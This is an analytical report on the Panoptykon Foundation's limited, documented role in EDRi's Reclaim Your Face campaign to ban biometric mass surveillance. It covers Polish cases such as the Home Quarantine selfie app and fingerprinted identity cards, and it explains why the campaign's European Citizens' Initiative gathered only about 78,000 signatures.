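# Panoptykon Foundation's role in the Reclaim Your Face campaign against biometric mass surveillance

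## What was Reclaim Your Face, and what did it want banned?

Reclaim Your Face is a European campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance, such as facial recognition used on everyone who walks through a station or a square. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, leads it with groups in individual countries. Twelve organisations, including the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, launched the campaign in November 2020, while the European Commission was preparing what became the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. In 2021 and 2022 the coalition collected signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, an official procedure for asking the Commission to propose a law.

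### Verification and identification

Facial recognition software finds a face in a photo or video frame, measures it and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that represents that face. It then calculates how similar the template is to one or more stored templates. The operator decides how similar they must be to count as a match, so a match is a prediction and can be wrong. Faces are one kind of biometric data, meaning data from a person's body or behaviour that can identify that person. Reclaim Your Face's primer, *Secretive. Unlawful. Inhumane*, also lists fingerprints, irises, voice, typing rhythm and way of walking.

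When someone unlocks a phone with their face, the software makes a single comparison to check that they are who they claim to be. This is called verification, and the person knowingly takes part. Remote biometric identification (RBI) compares people with a whole database, at a distance and without their active involvement. EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) reports that Belgian police unlawfully ran live facial recognition cameras at Brussels airport in 2019. The cameras checked every visitor against a watch list, which is real-time RBI. Searching stored footage later is called post RBI.

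EU regulators recognise the same difference. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, contrasts using a dedicated interface with identifying people in an uncontrolled environment, with "a very varied spectrum" of uses in between. The law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #28* that the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act exclude verification from the definition of RBI.

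Reclaim Your Face uses the term "biometric mass surveillance", which is broader than remote biometric identification (RBI). The campaign defines it as any monitoring, tracking or other processing of biometric data "in an indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted manner". EDRi adds that it happens on a large scale and without the knowledge or control of passers-by. The term applies whether the operator is a police force, a school or a shop.

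The system also does not have to name anyone. *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance* (Jakubowska and Naranjo, 2020), the EDRi position paper from which the campaign grew, treats any processing that singles one person out from others as identification. It also includes software that claims to detect emotions or suspicious behaviour. The term "arbitrarily-targeted" covers systems that single out a group, such as migrants or people at a protest, without good grounds.

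The limits of this definition are unclear. Jakubowska and Naranjo count iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that included an automated lie detector for travellers at the border, as mass surveillance. They concede that it did not indiscriminately process the data of passers-by, but they include it because it did not target specific individuals of lawful interest. The definition clearly excludes phone unlocking. It is also meant to exclude surveillance of a particular suspect, which they leave to the strict controls of existing law.

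### The case for a ban

The argument starts from the fact that a camera used to find one wanted person has to process every face in view, because the software can only identify that person by comparing faces. EDRi counts this as surveillance of everyone, even if the operator deletes the data afterwards. Jakubowska and Naranjo compare it to a perpetual police line-up. They point out that the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police work, distinguishes people whom the police have serious grounds to suspect from everyone else. This is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on predicting abuse.

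Facial recognition also threatens anonymity. Ordinary CCTV records what happens in one place, while cameras with facial recognition let the operator identify people and follow them from place to place and through old recordings. People cannot replace their faces to avoid this. Jakubowska and Naranjo also expect function creep, the gradual spread of a system to purposes beyond its original one. They cite as a precedent the bulk collection of communications metadata, which states introduced to find terrorists and later extended to crimes such as burglary.

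Jakubowska and Naranjo infer that people who lose their anonymity will stay away from protests and meetings. They rely on a 1983 judgment about the national census, in which the German Constitutional Court reasoned that people who expect officials to record their attendance at a meeting may decide not to exercise their right to attend. EDRi adds a case from Slovenia, where police combined facial recognition with social media monitoring to target protesters in 2020. The inference is plausible, but it rests on judicial reasoning and reports from human rights bodies. Jakubowska and Naranjo do not measure how many people such surveillance keeps away.

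The last step is legal. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a measure that limits a right must have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and leave the "essence" of the right intact. Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that untargeted scanning fails the necessity test because it is never the least intrusive option. Their example is a high school in Marseille that planned to use facial recognition to check pupils at the gate. The French data protection authority objected that identity badges would be enough.

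They also make a stronger claim, that mass scanning violates the essence of privacy and is therefore unlawful whatever its benefits. They rely on the first *Schrems* case (2015), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that generalised access by public authorities to the content of people's communications compromises that essence. Extending this to faces is an analogy, and it might not hold, given a case in their own footnote. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the same court found that blanket retention of communications data did not compromise the essence of privacy, because the law covered metadata and not content. None of the judgments they cite settles whether a log of who crossed a square is more like the content of a letter or the record that someone posted one.

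Jakubowska and Naranjo cite research showing that error rates are much higher for people of colour, especially women of colour. But they argue that a system that made no errors could be even worse, because it would profile and track people more effectively, so better software would not resolve their objections.

Jakubowska and Naranjo argue that a new ban was needed, even if mass scanning already broke EU law, because enforcement had failed. By their count, at least 15 European countries, including Poland, had experimented with the technology in public spaces by May 2020, and they say data protection authorities lacked the money and political backing to stop it. EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020) likens the situation to "whack-a-mole", with regulators and activists chasing one deployment after another. According to EDRi, Margrethe Vestager, then the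 EU commissioner in charge of digital policy, had just announced that the EU needed no additional rules on biometrics.

### Could narrow police use be proportionate?

Many people who dislike surveillance would accept the police scanning one station for one afternoon to find a dozen people suspected of serious crimes, if a judge allowed it and the system deleted every face that did not match. Andrea Jelinek, then chair of the EDPB, said in *EDPB adopts guidelines on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022) that modern technologies help the police to identify suspects of serious crimes swiftly, but have to be necessary and proportionate. The EDPB (2023) kept that test in its final guidelines and repeated its call for a ban on some uses. The board's position on scanning public places was close to the campaign's. According to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on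 facial recognition in policing*, the board still regarded remote identification there as "highly undesirable".

The campaign replies that only the watch list in such an operation is targeted. The scan covers everyone because, as Jakubowska and Naranjo put it, "random passersby are an inherent feature of public spaces". If scanning them all violates the essence of their rights, a judge's approval cannot justify it. In its response to the EDPB's draft guidelines, EDRi (2022) repeated its demand that EU law fully prohibit untargeted police use.

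The reply does not rule out police biometrics as such. Jakubowska and Naranjo accept targeted identification checks, provided that they pass four hurdles:

- The use is strictly necessary and proportionate.
- A clear and public law authorises it.
- There are safeguards against abuse, including individual suspicion of a serious crime, independent authorisation and notice to the people affected.
- The authorities keep the data secure.

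Some of the paper's requirements are hard to reconcile with the rest of it. The paper calls for rules on destroying the data of people who are not targets, and for open criteria for putting someone on a watch list. Both requirements make most sense if some lawful operations will capture bystanders too, but the paper does not say how many bystanders turn a targeted check into mass surveillance. Someone who accepts the claim about the essence of privacy can ignore this question, because that claim already rules out the station scan. Everyone else has to weigh it case by case, and exceptions for the police became a central dispute in the negotiations on the AI Act.

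### From position paper to coalition

The European Commission created an opening for a campaign in February 2020, when it published a White Paper on AI. The Commission had reportedly considered a temporary ban on facial recognition but dropped it from the final text (Weiss, 2020, *Digital Rights Group Asks EU to Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*). The paper instead proposed classifying such systems as "high risk" and requiring checks on them.

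EDRi, then a network of 44 organisations, published Jakubowska and Naranjo's paper on 13 May 2020, during the public consultation on the White Paper. Three of the paper's six demands were that EU countries halt biometric processing that could amount to mass surveillance in public spaces, disclose all existing and planned systems, and abandon legislation that would permit more of them. The other three were that the Commission stop funding such projects, review the EU laws that contribute to them, and impose an immediate and indefinite ban, if necessary by taking governments to court.

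Jakubowska and Naranjo report that 28 organisations took part in the consultation on the draft. They thank eleven organisations and individuals as instrumental, but Panoptykon is not among them. A footnote cites a Panoptykon article on opacity as a choice in the design of AI systems. This is evidence that EDRi's staff read Panoptykon's work, but not that Panoptykon helped write the paper.

Accounts of when the campaign began differ by a month because the coalition formed before the public launch. Twelve organisations formed it in October 2020, according to EDRi's *Reclaim Your Face impact in 2021* (2021). The public launch followed on 12 November, the date EDRi gave two weeks later. That day was a Thursday, which matches a Politico report quoted in Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*.

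*Reclaim Your Face* (Seistrup, 2021), a post to an online discussion group, quotes the three demands on the launch website. Under "Transparency", the coalition called on authorities and companies to explain which tools they used, why, and what evidence showed they were needed. "Red lines" was the demand for a ban. Under "Respect for humans", the coalition called for authorities and companies to stop using the general public as "experimental test subjects". Only the ban was already a specific request to legislators. Transparency could become a legal duty to disclose, as in the May paper, while respect for humans seems to be the moral basis for the other two.

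The Reclaim Your Face coalition grew quickly. EDRi (2021) counted 22 groups on 11 January 2021 and 39 five weeks later (*New ECI calls Europeans to stand together*, 2021). The coalition had more than 65 that November, when a new German government endorsed a Europe-wide ban. Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) gives a total of 76 organisations from 20 member states. By then, the coalition included football supporters, a trade union federation and advocates for LGBTQ+ and Roma people as well as digital rights groups.

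### Panoptykon at the launch

The Panoptykon Foundation is a Polish non-governmental organisation that aims to keep surveillance under society's control. It follows legislation in Warsaw and Brussels, brings court cases, works with the media and runs educational projects, according to the European AI Fund's *Interview with Katarzyna Szymielewicz from Panoptykon*. Panoptykon is a member of the EDRi network. Szymielewicz, who co-founded Panoptykon and heads its strategy and advocacy, was EDRi's vice-president from 2012 to 2020, the year the campaign began. This establishes a link between the two organisations, but it is not evidence that she or Panoptykon designed the campaign.

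Seven organisations announced the campaign in Reclaim Your Face's launch press release: EDRi, Access Now and national groups from Italy, Greece, the Netherlands, Czechia and Serbia. The release lists Panoptykon among five "other organisations involved", with Privacy International, ARTICLE 19, the German Chaos Computer Club and the French La Quadrature du Net. EDRi's *Campaign "Reclaim Your Face" calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) describes actions from the same five countries as the national groups, such as Belgrade residents photographing and mapping the city's smart cameras. Two weeks later, EDRi also named France and Germany among the countries with national campaigns, but not Poland.

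## What did Panoptykon do in the campaign, and what was happening in Poland?

Panoptykon joined the coalition and contributed to its research on Poland. Before the campaign began, it had also criticised a government app that the campaign later used as evidence. In their launch release, July 2021 announcements and 2021 review, EDRi and Reclaim Your Face do not credit Panoptykon with any Polish event, information request or lawsuit. EDRi's researchers documented no live facial recognition in Polish public spaces, so campaigners had fewer obvious targets there than in Germany or the Netherlands.

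### Panoptykon's documented actions

The fullest source is a study that EDRi commissioned and published on 7 July 2021. In its chapter on Poland, Montag, Mcleod and colleagues (2021), in *A Legal Analysis of Biometric Mass Surveillance Practices*, cite four articles by Panoptykon, all of them older than the campaign. Together with the launch release and the study's acknowledgements, they give this list:

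| Date | Type | What Panoptykon did |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2016 | Article | Raised concerns about Poland's new anti-terrorism law |
| 18 December 2019 | Article | Reported that the European Court of Human Rights wanted the government to explain the lack of control over surveillance by intelligence agencies |
| 25 March 2020 | Questions and answers | Explained the Home Quarantine app and its risks |
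| 31 March 2020 | Article | Argued that making the app compulsory would not make it effective |
| 12 November 2020 | Coalition work | Supported the launch of Reclaim Your Face |
| By July 2021 | Research | Made an unspecified contribution to EDRi's study |

In November 2020, the Polish human rights ombudsman wrote to the prime minister to ask how the government assessed the app, and cited Panoptykon's questions and answers about it in a footnote (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2020). Panoptykon had published them more than seven months before Reclaim Your Face launched, so the citation is evidence of Panoptykon's influence in Poland, not of its work for the campaign.

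At the launch, the organisers listed Panoptykon only among "other organisations involved". Reclaim Your Face's *NEW REPORT*, an article about the study, later lists it as one of 22 organisations leading the movement, so its standing in the coalition seems to have risen. According to EDRi's review of 2021, the leading organisations and the Brussels office coordinated research on where authorities used the technology and which laws governed it, but EDRi does not say what each organisation did.

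The campaign had a Polish name, "Odzyskaj swoją twarz", and a Polish page on its website. It also offered a Polish form for signing the citizens' initiative on paper, Reclaim Your Face's *Formularz deklaracji poparcia dla europejskiej inicjatywy obywatelskiej* (2021). EDRi issued a Polish summary of the study by Montag, Mcleod and colleagues, *The Rise and Rise of Biometric Mass Surveillance in the EU*, but does not name a translator. Panoptykon would have been an obvious choice, but the research team had its own Polish speaker. The foreword's translator reversed the app's name and turned EDRi's claim that the justification for biometric identity cards "lacks legitimacy" into a claim that it has no legal basis. Panoptykon had written about the app twice and would probably have caught the error in the name, which is weak evidence that it did not edit the text.

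EDRi's launch accounts describe no Polish actions, and its review of 2021 lists successes in Serbia, Portugal, Italy and Hamburg but none in Poland. This suggests that EDRi had no Polish victory to report, but Panoptykon may still have been active, because a list of successes leaves out work that has not produced one. Several of the successes were responses to specific measures, such as bills in Serbia and Portugal that would have enabled biometric mass surveillance. The study suggests that Polish campaigners had no comparable system or bill to stop.

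### How EDRi's study came about

The six authors were law students at the University of Edinburgh, working for the student-run Edinburgh International Justice Initiative. They state that they are not lawyers and do not give legal advice. Fraser Rodger and Mateusz Pełka researched Poland. They looked for uses of biometric data that might count as mass surveillance, then checked them against Polish, EU and human rights law. They did not inspect any of the systems. They cite statutes, government web pages, news reports and civil society publications, but no information requests to Polish authorities.

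EDRi thanks Panoptykon for "a particular contribution" without describing it, and uses the same words for Bits of Freedom, the Chaos Computer Club and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The students thank Ella Jakubowska of EDRi for putting them in touch with important contacts, so Panoptykon may have advised them directly. Panoptykon's published work certainly shaped the chapter, since the students use it as their source for what the quarantine app was meant to do, the ministry's early assurance that the app would stay voluntary, and two of their main criticisms.

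### The Home Quarantine app

The Polish government launched the app, "Kwarantanna domowa", on 19 March 2020 to check that people in quarantine stayed at home. *Regulamin aplikacji „Kwarantanna domowa”*, an early version of the terms of use on gov.pl, describes it as voluntary, but the government made it compulsory from 1 April. According to later guidance on gov.pl, people who did not install or use it risked a fine, and those who falsely claimed to have no suitable phone risked prosecution. The gov.pl rules exempted only people without a suitable phone and people who were blind or partially sighted.

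A person in quarantine received a text message with instructions to install the app, then took a selfie at the declared address to serve as the reference photo. Privacy International's *Poland* explains that the app then sent unscheduled requests for new selfies, and the user had 20 minutes to answer each one. Software compared the new face with the reference photo and checked the phone's location. If the user missed the deadline, the app automatically alerted the police.

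Montag and colleagues accept that the app had a basis in Polish law and seemed at first sight to fit the public health exception in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, but they argue that it was unnecessary. In the eight days before the launch, police had checked 83,000 people in quarantine and found about 600 probable breaches (0.7 per cent). The students argue that a voluntary app, or high fines and an advertising campaign, would probably have been enough.

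The low breach rate is weaker evidence than they suggest, because police officers were visiting people unannounced at the time. The government introduced the app to replace those visits, and the rate doesn't show that people would have complied without any checks.

The students' other criticisms concern what happened to the data:

- The ministry deleted photos only when a user's account was deactivated, although each check was over within moments. It kept other personal data for six years.
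- TakeTask, the private company that built the app in three days, was among the recipients of the data, and the students see no clear reason why it needed them.
- Panoptykon warned that almost no data protection rules bound the intelligence services. If they intercepted the photos, they could use them for surveillance or to train facial recognition software.

The app fits the campaign's definition poorly. It checked a known person against their own photo, at home and with their participation, whereas the campaign mainly targeted the scanning of passers-by. The argument for including it is that the state imposed it on everyone in quarantine without suspecting any of them of breaking the rules. The students define mass surveillance more widely, as any processing of personal data that is not lawfully targeted at a specific individual. That definition may cover the app, but it arguably also covers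 automated passport gates.

Reclaim Your Face also misreported the evidence. It announced that Polish police had used the system to visit people whose quarantine was over. EDRi's foreword and its *Booklet*, a longer announcement of the study, make the same claim. In their chapter on Poland, the students instead report that, according to Panoptykon, police were still visiting people who were using the app. This suggests the app was failing to save police time, but it isn't evidence that officers abused the data. The chapter's source is a Panoptykon article of 25 March 2020, six days after the launch, so it may describe only the app's first week.

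### The government's case for the app

The Polish police advertised the app in a leaflet as a way to send a photo instead of receiving a visit from officers. This argument is reasonable, because people in quarantine already had to prove that they were at home, and a selfie may be less intrusive than a police car outside the house. The app also made officers' work easier when the number of people in quarantine was rising quickly, as a police spokesman in Pajęczno county told Radio ZW, a local station.

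The digital affairs ministry also told the ombudsman that the duty to use the app came from a statute and covered only people in quarantine, meaning healthy people who had been exposed to the virus, and not patients isolating at home (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2020). This answers the complaint that the ministry was monitoring the sick, but not whether it needed facial recognition.

The case for the app depends on whether it replaced police visits. In Pajęczno county, only 19 of the 284 people in quarantine had installed it, so the police still had to check almost everyone by other means. People also complained to the ombudsman that the app would not install or did not register tasks they had completed. AlgorithmWatch's *Inside Poland's stay-at-home “selfie” app* reports that users called it a joke. This evidence is too limited to show how the app performed nationally, but it supports Panoptykon's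 argument that making the app compulsory would not make it effective.

### Fingerprints in identity cards

Every adult Polish citizen must have an identity card. In 2021 parliament passed a bill to add fingerprints to the card's electronic layer and to classify the facial image stored there as biometric data. The bill exempted only children under 12 and people whose fingerprints officials could not physically take. Anyone else who refused would not get a card and would therefore break the law. Montag and colleagues argue that, for this reason, nobody could meaningfully consent.

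The bill implemented an EU regulation, which the European Commission justified on grounds of national security and free movement. The students reply that most people use their cards for everyday purposes in their own country, such as taking out a loan, and that an impact assessment for the regulation had recommended making fingerprints optional. In an unfavourable precedent, *Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that compulsory fingerprints in passports were proportionate. The students answer that identity cards, unlike passports, are compulsory in Poland, which may call for a stricter test.

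Their stronger objection is to storage and access. Under the bill, the state would keep fingerprints in the central register for no more than 90 days after issuing a card, but would keep facial images indefinitely. Prosecutors, intelligence agencies and the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau could obtain fingerprint data. The students found it unclear whether these bodies could do so only through the register. If they had another route, a second database might exist without the 90-day limit. This is an inference from a gap in the bill's wording, and the students offer no evidence of such a database.

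The register could make biometric mass surveillance much easier, because it is a ready-made database of the adult population's names and faces. Issuing the cards is not itself such surveillance in the campaign's usual sense, because nobody is watching a public place.

### Pegasus

Pegasus is spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Its operator can take over a phone, read almost everything on it and switch on the microphone and camera. In 2018 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab found signs of an operator active in Poland since November 2017. Auditors had meanwhile discovered a payment of 25 million złoty from a fund for crime victims to the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau. The broadcaster TVN24 reported that the money had paid for spyware. The bureau denied buying a mass surveillance system. Montag and colleagues call this an indirect denial because Pegasus is a tool for targeted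 surveillance.

The students object mainly to the lack of control. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2014 that the country's surveillance framework violated the right to privacy, and recommended creating an independent oversight body and notifying the people concerned. Parliament passed two surveillance laws in 2016 without creating that body. The students add that a change to criminal procedure that year allowed courts to accept much illegally obtained evidence.

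The Pegasus case has the weakest connection to the campaign of the three Polish cases. The students argue that an operator could apply face or voice recognition to what a phone records, but they give no example of anyone in Poland doing so. The campaign's definition includes arbitrary targeting, so the use of Pegasus against political opponents could qualify if it involved biometric data. Otherwise it is a serious surveillance problem that the definition doesn't cover. EDRi makes stronger claims in its introduction to the chapter than the students do in the chapter. EDRi writes that Pegasus "has been deployed widely in Poland" despite a "total lack of oversight", while the students conclude that the bureau probably bought it and that parliamentary, judicial and administrative bodies had limited powers of control.

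### Databases before cameras

EDRi's main conclusion about Poland, in its foreword to the study, is that the authorities were less interested in live facial recognition in public than in building databases and infrastructure that could support it later. The students likewise conclude that none of the three cases had become full-scale remote biometric identification. This is hard to reconcile with EDRi's earlier claim that Poland had already experimented with the technology in public spaces, though the students warn that secret or unreported systems might exist. The Polish data protection authority had not dealt with any such system, but it had not investigated the app, the cards or Pegasus either. Its only GDPR fine over biometric data was against a primary school in Gdańsk that scanned children's fingerprints to check whether they had paid for lunch.

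EDRi predicts that Poland will follow Germany and the Netherlands in turning databases into surveillance. The Dutch chapter describes how police use facial recognition to compare faces in private security camera footage with a criminal justice database. Poland already had the photos but would still need the software and a decision to use it. The students do not show that countries with such databases usually take that step, so the prediction is best read as a warning.

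This made Poland a difficult place to campaign. In Belgrade, residents could photograph and map the cameras they opposed. Polish campaigners were dealing with an emergency app, a card that had to include fingerprints under an EU regulation, and spyware that the government would not confirm it had bought. A ban on scanning public spaces would not have removed any of them. The practical remedies were to repeal the duty to use the app, limit how long the state kept facial images and who could see them, and create an independent body to oversee the intelligence services. Panoptykon had been writing about the lack of such oversight since at least 2019.

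Poland was also marginal in the publicity. EDRi's press release for the study, *Biometric mass surveillance flourishes in Germany and the Netherlands* (2021), describes Poland only as "starting to catch up", and the national group it quotes is Bits of Freedom, from the Netherlands. EDRi's longer announcement and the campaign's own article mention only the app and the spyware as Polish examples. Both leave out the identity cards, which were the best evidence for the finding about databases.

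## How did the European Citizens' Initiative work, and how far did it get?

Reclaim Your Face collected about 78,000 of the one million signatures it needed for its European Citizens' Initiative (ECI). A million signatures would have obliged the European Commission to answer the request, but not to propose a law. According to EDRi's *ECI*, an article from the start of the signature collection, the coalition chose this demanding procedure because corporate lobbyists dominated the debate on facial recognition. The Commission had called for a broad public debate in its White Paper but had not organised one.

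### From registration to reply

Organisers first ask the European Commission to register their initiative. The Commission checks whether it has the power to propose what they want, and whether the request is abusive, frivolous or contrary to the EU's values. It does not yet judge the merits, as it pointed out in its press release on the Reclaim Your Face initiative, *Europejska inicjatywa obywatelska* (2021).

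The organisers applied to register the coalition's initiative on 15 October 2020, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2021). On 11 November, the day before the campaign's public launch, the Commission told them that it could not register the whole text. An ECI can only request a proposal for a legal act, but they had also asked the Commission to issue a recommendation, start infringement procedures and carry out research. They submitted an amended version on 7 December, and the Commission registered it on 7 January 2021.

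Organisers then have six months to start collecting signatures and, once they start, normally 12 months to finish. They need one million in total, including a minimum number in each of at least seven member states. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total number of seats. Only EU citizens old enough to vote in European elections can sign. EDRi's *Who, What, Why?* called this unfair because it shut out undocumented people and other residents without EU citizenship.

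After the collection, national authorities check the signatures of their own citizens, and an initiative can still fail at this stage. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)787* (2023), a report on how the procedure was working, gives the example of "Eat original! Unmask your food", which did not reach the minimum in seven countries after the checks.

If the initiative passes, the organisers submit it to the Commission. According to the European Commission's slides for national experts, *European citizens' initiative latest developments* (2021), the Commission must meet the organisers within one month of submission, the Parliament must hold a public hearing within three months, and the Commission must publish a formal reply within six. The Commission can accept or reject the request, but it must give reasons.

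The Commission was legally required only to respond to an initiative that met the conditions, though EDRi told supporters that the procedure was "legally binding on the European Commission" in such cases. Minority SafePack, an initiative on minority languages and cultures, had more than 1.1 million valid signatures, and the Commission replied to it in January 2021. By November, its organisers were challenging the Commission in court.

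### The text of the request

The organisers' central demand, quoted in the European Commission's decision, was a ban "in law and in practice" on indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted uses of biometrics that can lead to unlawful mass surveillance. The ban would apply to public and private bodies and cover development and trials as well as routine use.

This wording is less absolute than the campaign's slogans. The request opens with a call to "strictly regulate" biometric technologies, and it rules out intrusive systems only "insofar as" they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference with people's rights. A government could agree with the request and still argue that its own cameras were proportionate.

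The annex, which Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* reproduces, is much harder to read this way. The organisers ask there for an explicit ban on biometric identification and profiling in publicly accessible spaces, including online, because, they say, these practices lead to inherently disproportionate surveillance. The European Commission allowed for both readings. It named two possible legal bases in the EU treaties, one for data protection and one for the internal market, and wrote that the choice would depend on whether the new law banned biometrics or strictly regulated them.

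The organisers also listed four accompanying measures in the annex. The Commission left all four out of the registration because none was a request for a legal act. It offered to consider three if it ever proposed a law: guidance for member states, a role for data protection authorities, and the use of existing ethics guidelines on AI. It made no such offer about the fourth, an end to Commission funding for research on biometric mass surveillance.

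### The count

Signature collection opened on 17 February 2021 and was due to close a year later. During the pandemic, the Commission could extend collections by three months at a time if restrictions seriously hampered organisers in at least seven member states, or in states that together had more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. Soon after the opening, EDRi was working towards a deadline of 1 May 2022. The Commission later moved it to 1 August, which gave the coalition about 17 and a half months in total.

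Reclaim Your Face displayed a running total of signatures on its homepage and gave other totals in its news posts, including *Our voices have been heard*. The final figure comes from *Ongoing ECIs* (2026), a list of all registered initiatives on citizens-initiative.eu, which the Commission does not run. The figure is consistent with the "almost 80 thousand" that the organisers announced on the last day.

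| Date | Signatures | Approximate daily average since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2021 | 31,284 | 2,600 (since the opening) |
| 21 June 2021 | over 55,000 | 210 |
| October 2021 | over 61,000 | 50 |
| 2 May 2022 | 70,864 | 50 |
| 1 August 2022 | 78,092 | 80 |

The initiative collected about 78,000 signatures, 7.8 per cent of the one million it needed. To succeed, the organisers had to average about 1,900 signatures a day. They exceeded that rate in the first 12 days, when they gathered 40 per cent of their final total, and then fell far below it. The campaign seems to have quickly reached people who already followed digital rights groups and then struggled to reach anyone else.

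Signature numbers recovered slightly at the end, when volunteers were collecting on paper in cities such as Milan, Rome, Athens and Prague. Reclaim Your Face had trained more than 80 people for this work. It doesn't report how many signatures they collected, so the approaching deadline may explain the rise just as well.

The initiative did not come close to verification. It is not among the seven that the European Commission lists as having gone through national checks between January 2020 and late 2023, so its count of 78,092 signatures may include some invalid ones. Its total was middling for a failed initiative. Citizens-initiative.eu gives figures for two others that closed on the same day: 254,027 signatures for Right to Cure and 3,192 for an initiative on green garden roofs.

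### Poland's threshold and Panoptykon's role

Poland's threshold was 36,660 signatures, which is its 52 seats in the Parliament multiplied by the 705 total seats when the Commission registered the initiative. When Reclaim Your Face closed the collection, it published no figure for Poland and only one national count, for Germany, where almost 30,000 people had signed, less than half of the 67,680 needed there.

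Poland is very unlikely to have reached its threshold of 36,660 signatures. Excluding Germany, the campaign collected roughly 48,000 signatures across the other 26 member states. Poles would have had to provide more than three quarters of these, even though the campaign was much more visible in Italy, Czechia, Greece and Portugal.

Panoptykon had no formal role that the organisers made public. The two official contact persons were Diego Naranjo of EDRi and Riccardo Coluccini of the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group. EU rules require at least seven organisers living in seven member states, but the European Commission named only these two in its decision, so someone from Panoptykon may have been among the others.

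Panoptykon was not a declared funder either. Reclaim Your Face lists contributions of €46,786 up to August 2021, with €2,000 from the German group Digitalcourage and the rest from EDRi. But its homepage listed Panoptykon as one of 18 groups leading the movement at the end of February 2021, before the July 2021 study, and still included it among 22 in May 2022.

The organisers' accounts contain no sign of a signature drive in Poland. Reclaim Your Face names five countries where activists collected signatures on paper and describes national campaigns in six, without mentioning Poland or Panoptykon in either context. Poles could sign online or on the Polish paper form. Panoptykon may well have asked its supporters to do so, since a summary written in Brussels might not mention a newsletter appeal. But no documented appeal links Panoptykon to any number of signatures.

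### Why so few people signed

Signing an ECI requires much more personal data than signing an ordinary online petition. Germans had to give their address and date of birth, and Poles a personal identification number. This was awkward for a campaign against data collection, and Reclaim Your Face explained on its homepage that national authorities set these requirements. EDRi added that the signatures went into an encrypted database and that the German information security office had certified the system.

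There is good evidence that requiring personal data deters people from signing. In a European Commission survey, organisers of various initiatives cited reluctance to provide such data as one of the obstacles they mentioned most often. The effect may well have been stronger among people worried about surveillance, but this is conjecture.

The identification number requirement alone cannot explain a low Polish count. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2024) added up the verified signatures of ten successful initiatives, and Poland ranked sixth among the member states. Italy, Hungary and Spain, which also required a number for Reclaim Your Face, ranked higher. Germany supplied about a third of the signatures for the ten initiatives, close to its 38 per cent share of Reclaim Your Face's total, so the German result doesn't show that a lighter data requirement gave the campaign an unusual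 advantage there.

The Commission granted the extension because the pandemic made street campaigning difficult. The pandemic probably had only a modest effect on the campaign's total. Over 90 per cent of signatures for all initiatives from 2020 to late 2023 were collected online, according to the European Commission, and five initiatives passed one million in that period. One of them, Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics, started in August 2021 and gathered more than 1.2 million in a year.

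The same objection applies to limited public awareness, since the successful campaigns faced it too. EDRi wrote that most EU citizens did not know they could sign an ECI, and organisers of other initiatives told the Commission much the same. Campaigns differ in their means of overcoming that lack of awareness.

The organisers attribute the shortfall in signatures to their refusal to use targeted advertising on social media, which they call "surveillance ads". Reclaim Your Face claims that all six initiatives that had reached a million signatures by then used such advertising, but gives no source. The refusal is well documented and must have reduced the number of signatures, though nobody has estimated by how much.

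According to the same post, the coalition's 76 organisations had just over half a million supporters between them. Even if all of them had signed, the initiative would have fallen far short of its target, so the organisers had to win over many strangers without paying to reach them. Organisers of other initiatives told the Commission that big petition platforms such as Avaaz, WeMove and Campact had helped them, but none of these three appears on Reclaim Your Face's list of partners.

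Lack of sympathy for the cause is harder to assess. In the annex, the organisers cite a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in which 83 per cent of Europeans opposed sharing their face data with authorities. Opposing this does not necessarily mean supporting a complete ban on scanning public places, let alone being willing to give an identification number to call for one.

The Commission also proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two months after the collection opened. Some people may have concluded that the EU was already dealing with the problem, but this is conjecture. Daily signatures fell steeply sometime between the end of February and late June, and the counts don't show whether that was before or after the proposal. EDRi presented the proposal as a reason to sign, arguing that signatures would strengthen its position in the negotiations.

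The proposal weakened the ECI as a legal instrument. The ECI was meant to make the Commission consider proposing a law, and the Commission had now proposed one that covered part of the subject. Even if the organisers had submitted a million verified signatures on the closing day, the Commission could have waited until February 2023 to reply, almost two years after it published its draft.

### The organisers' claims of success

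The Reclaim Your Face organisers did not regard the initiative as a failure. In their closing post, they quoted an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, who called it the "most politically powerful ECI ever". They argued that direct contact with supporters had produced better conversations than advertising would have, and that the initiative had given them a reason to approach members of the European Parliament (MEPs) before the AI Act existed.

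They also took credit for the limited ban in the Commission's draft. Reclaim Your Face's *How can you influence the AI Act* described the mere appearance of the word "prohibit" as a huge success. Some influence is possible, because MEPs whom the coalition had been lobbying pressed the Commission for a ban before the draft came out. But the coalition had been demanding a ban since 2020, and neither post contains evidence from inside the Commission that the signatures changed the text.

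The signatures were useful in lobbying. In ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to MEPs* (2022), campaigners cited more than 70,000 of them in support of a full ban. Reclaim Your Face reports that both of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act backed a ban that month, after meetings, opinion articles and an open letter from 53 organisations. Because these efforts overlapped, it is impossible to isolate the ECI's contribution.

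Several of the national victories in the closing post have little to do with the ECI. Italian and Greek regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI after formal complaints, which did not depend on the number of signatures. The Serbian government withdrew its surveillance bill after a long campaign in Belgrade, and Serbian citizens could not sign the ECI because Serbia is not in the EU. These cases are better evidence for the value of the wider coalition, whose members could win locally without a million signatures.

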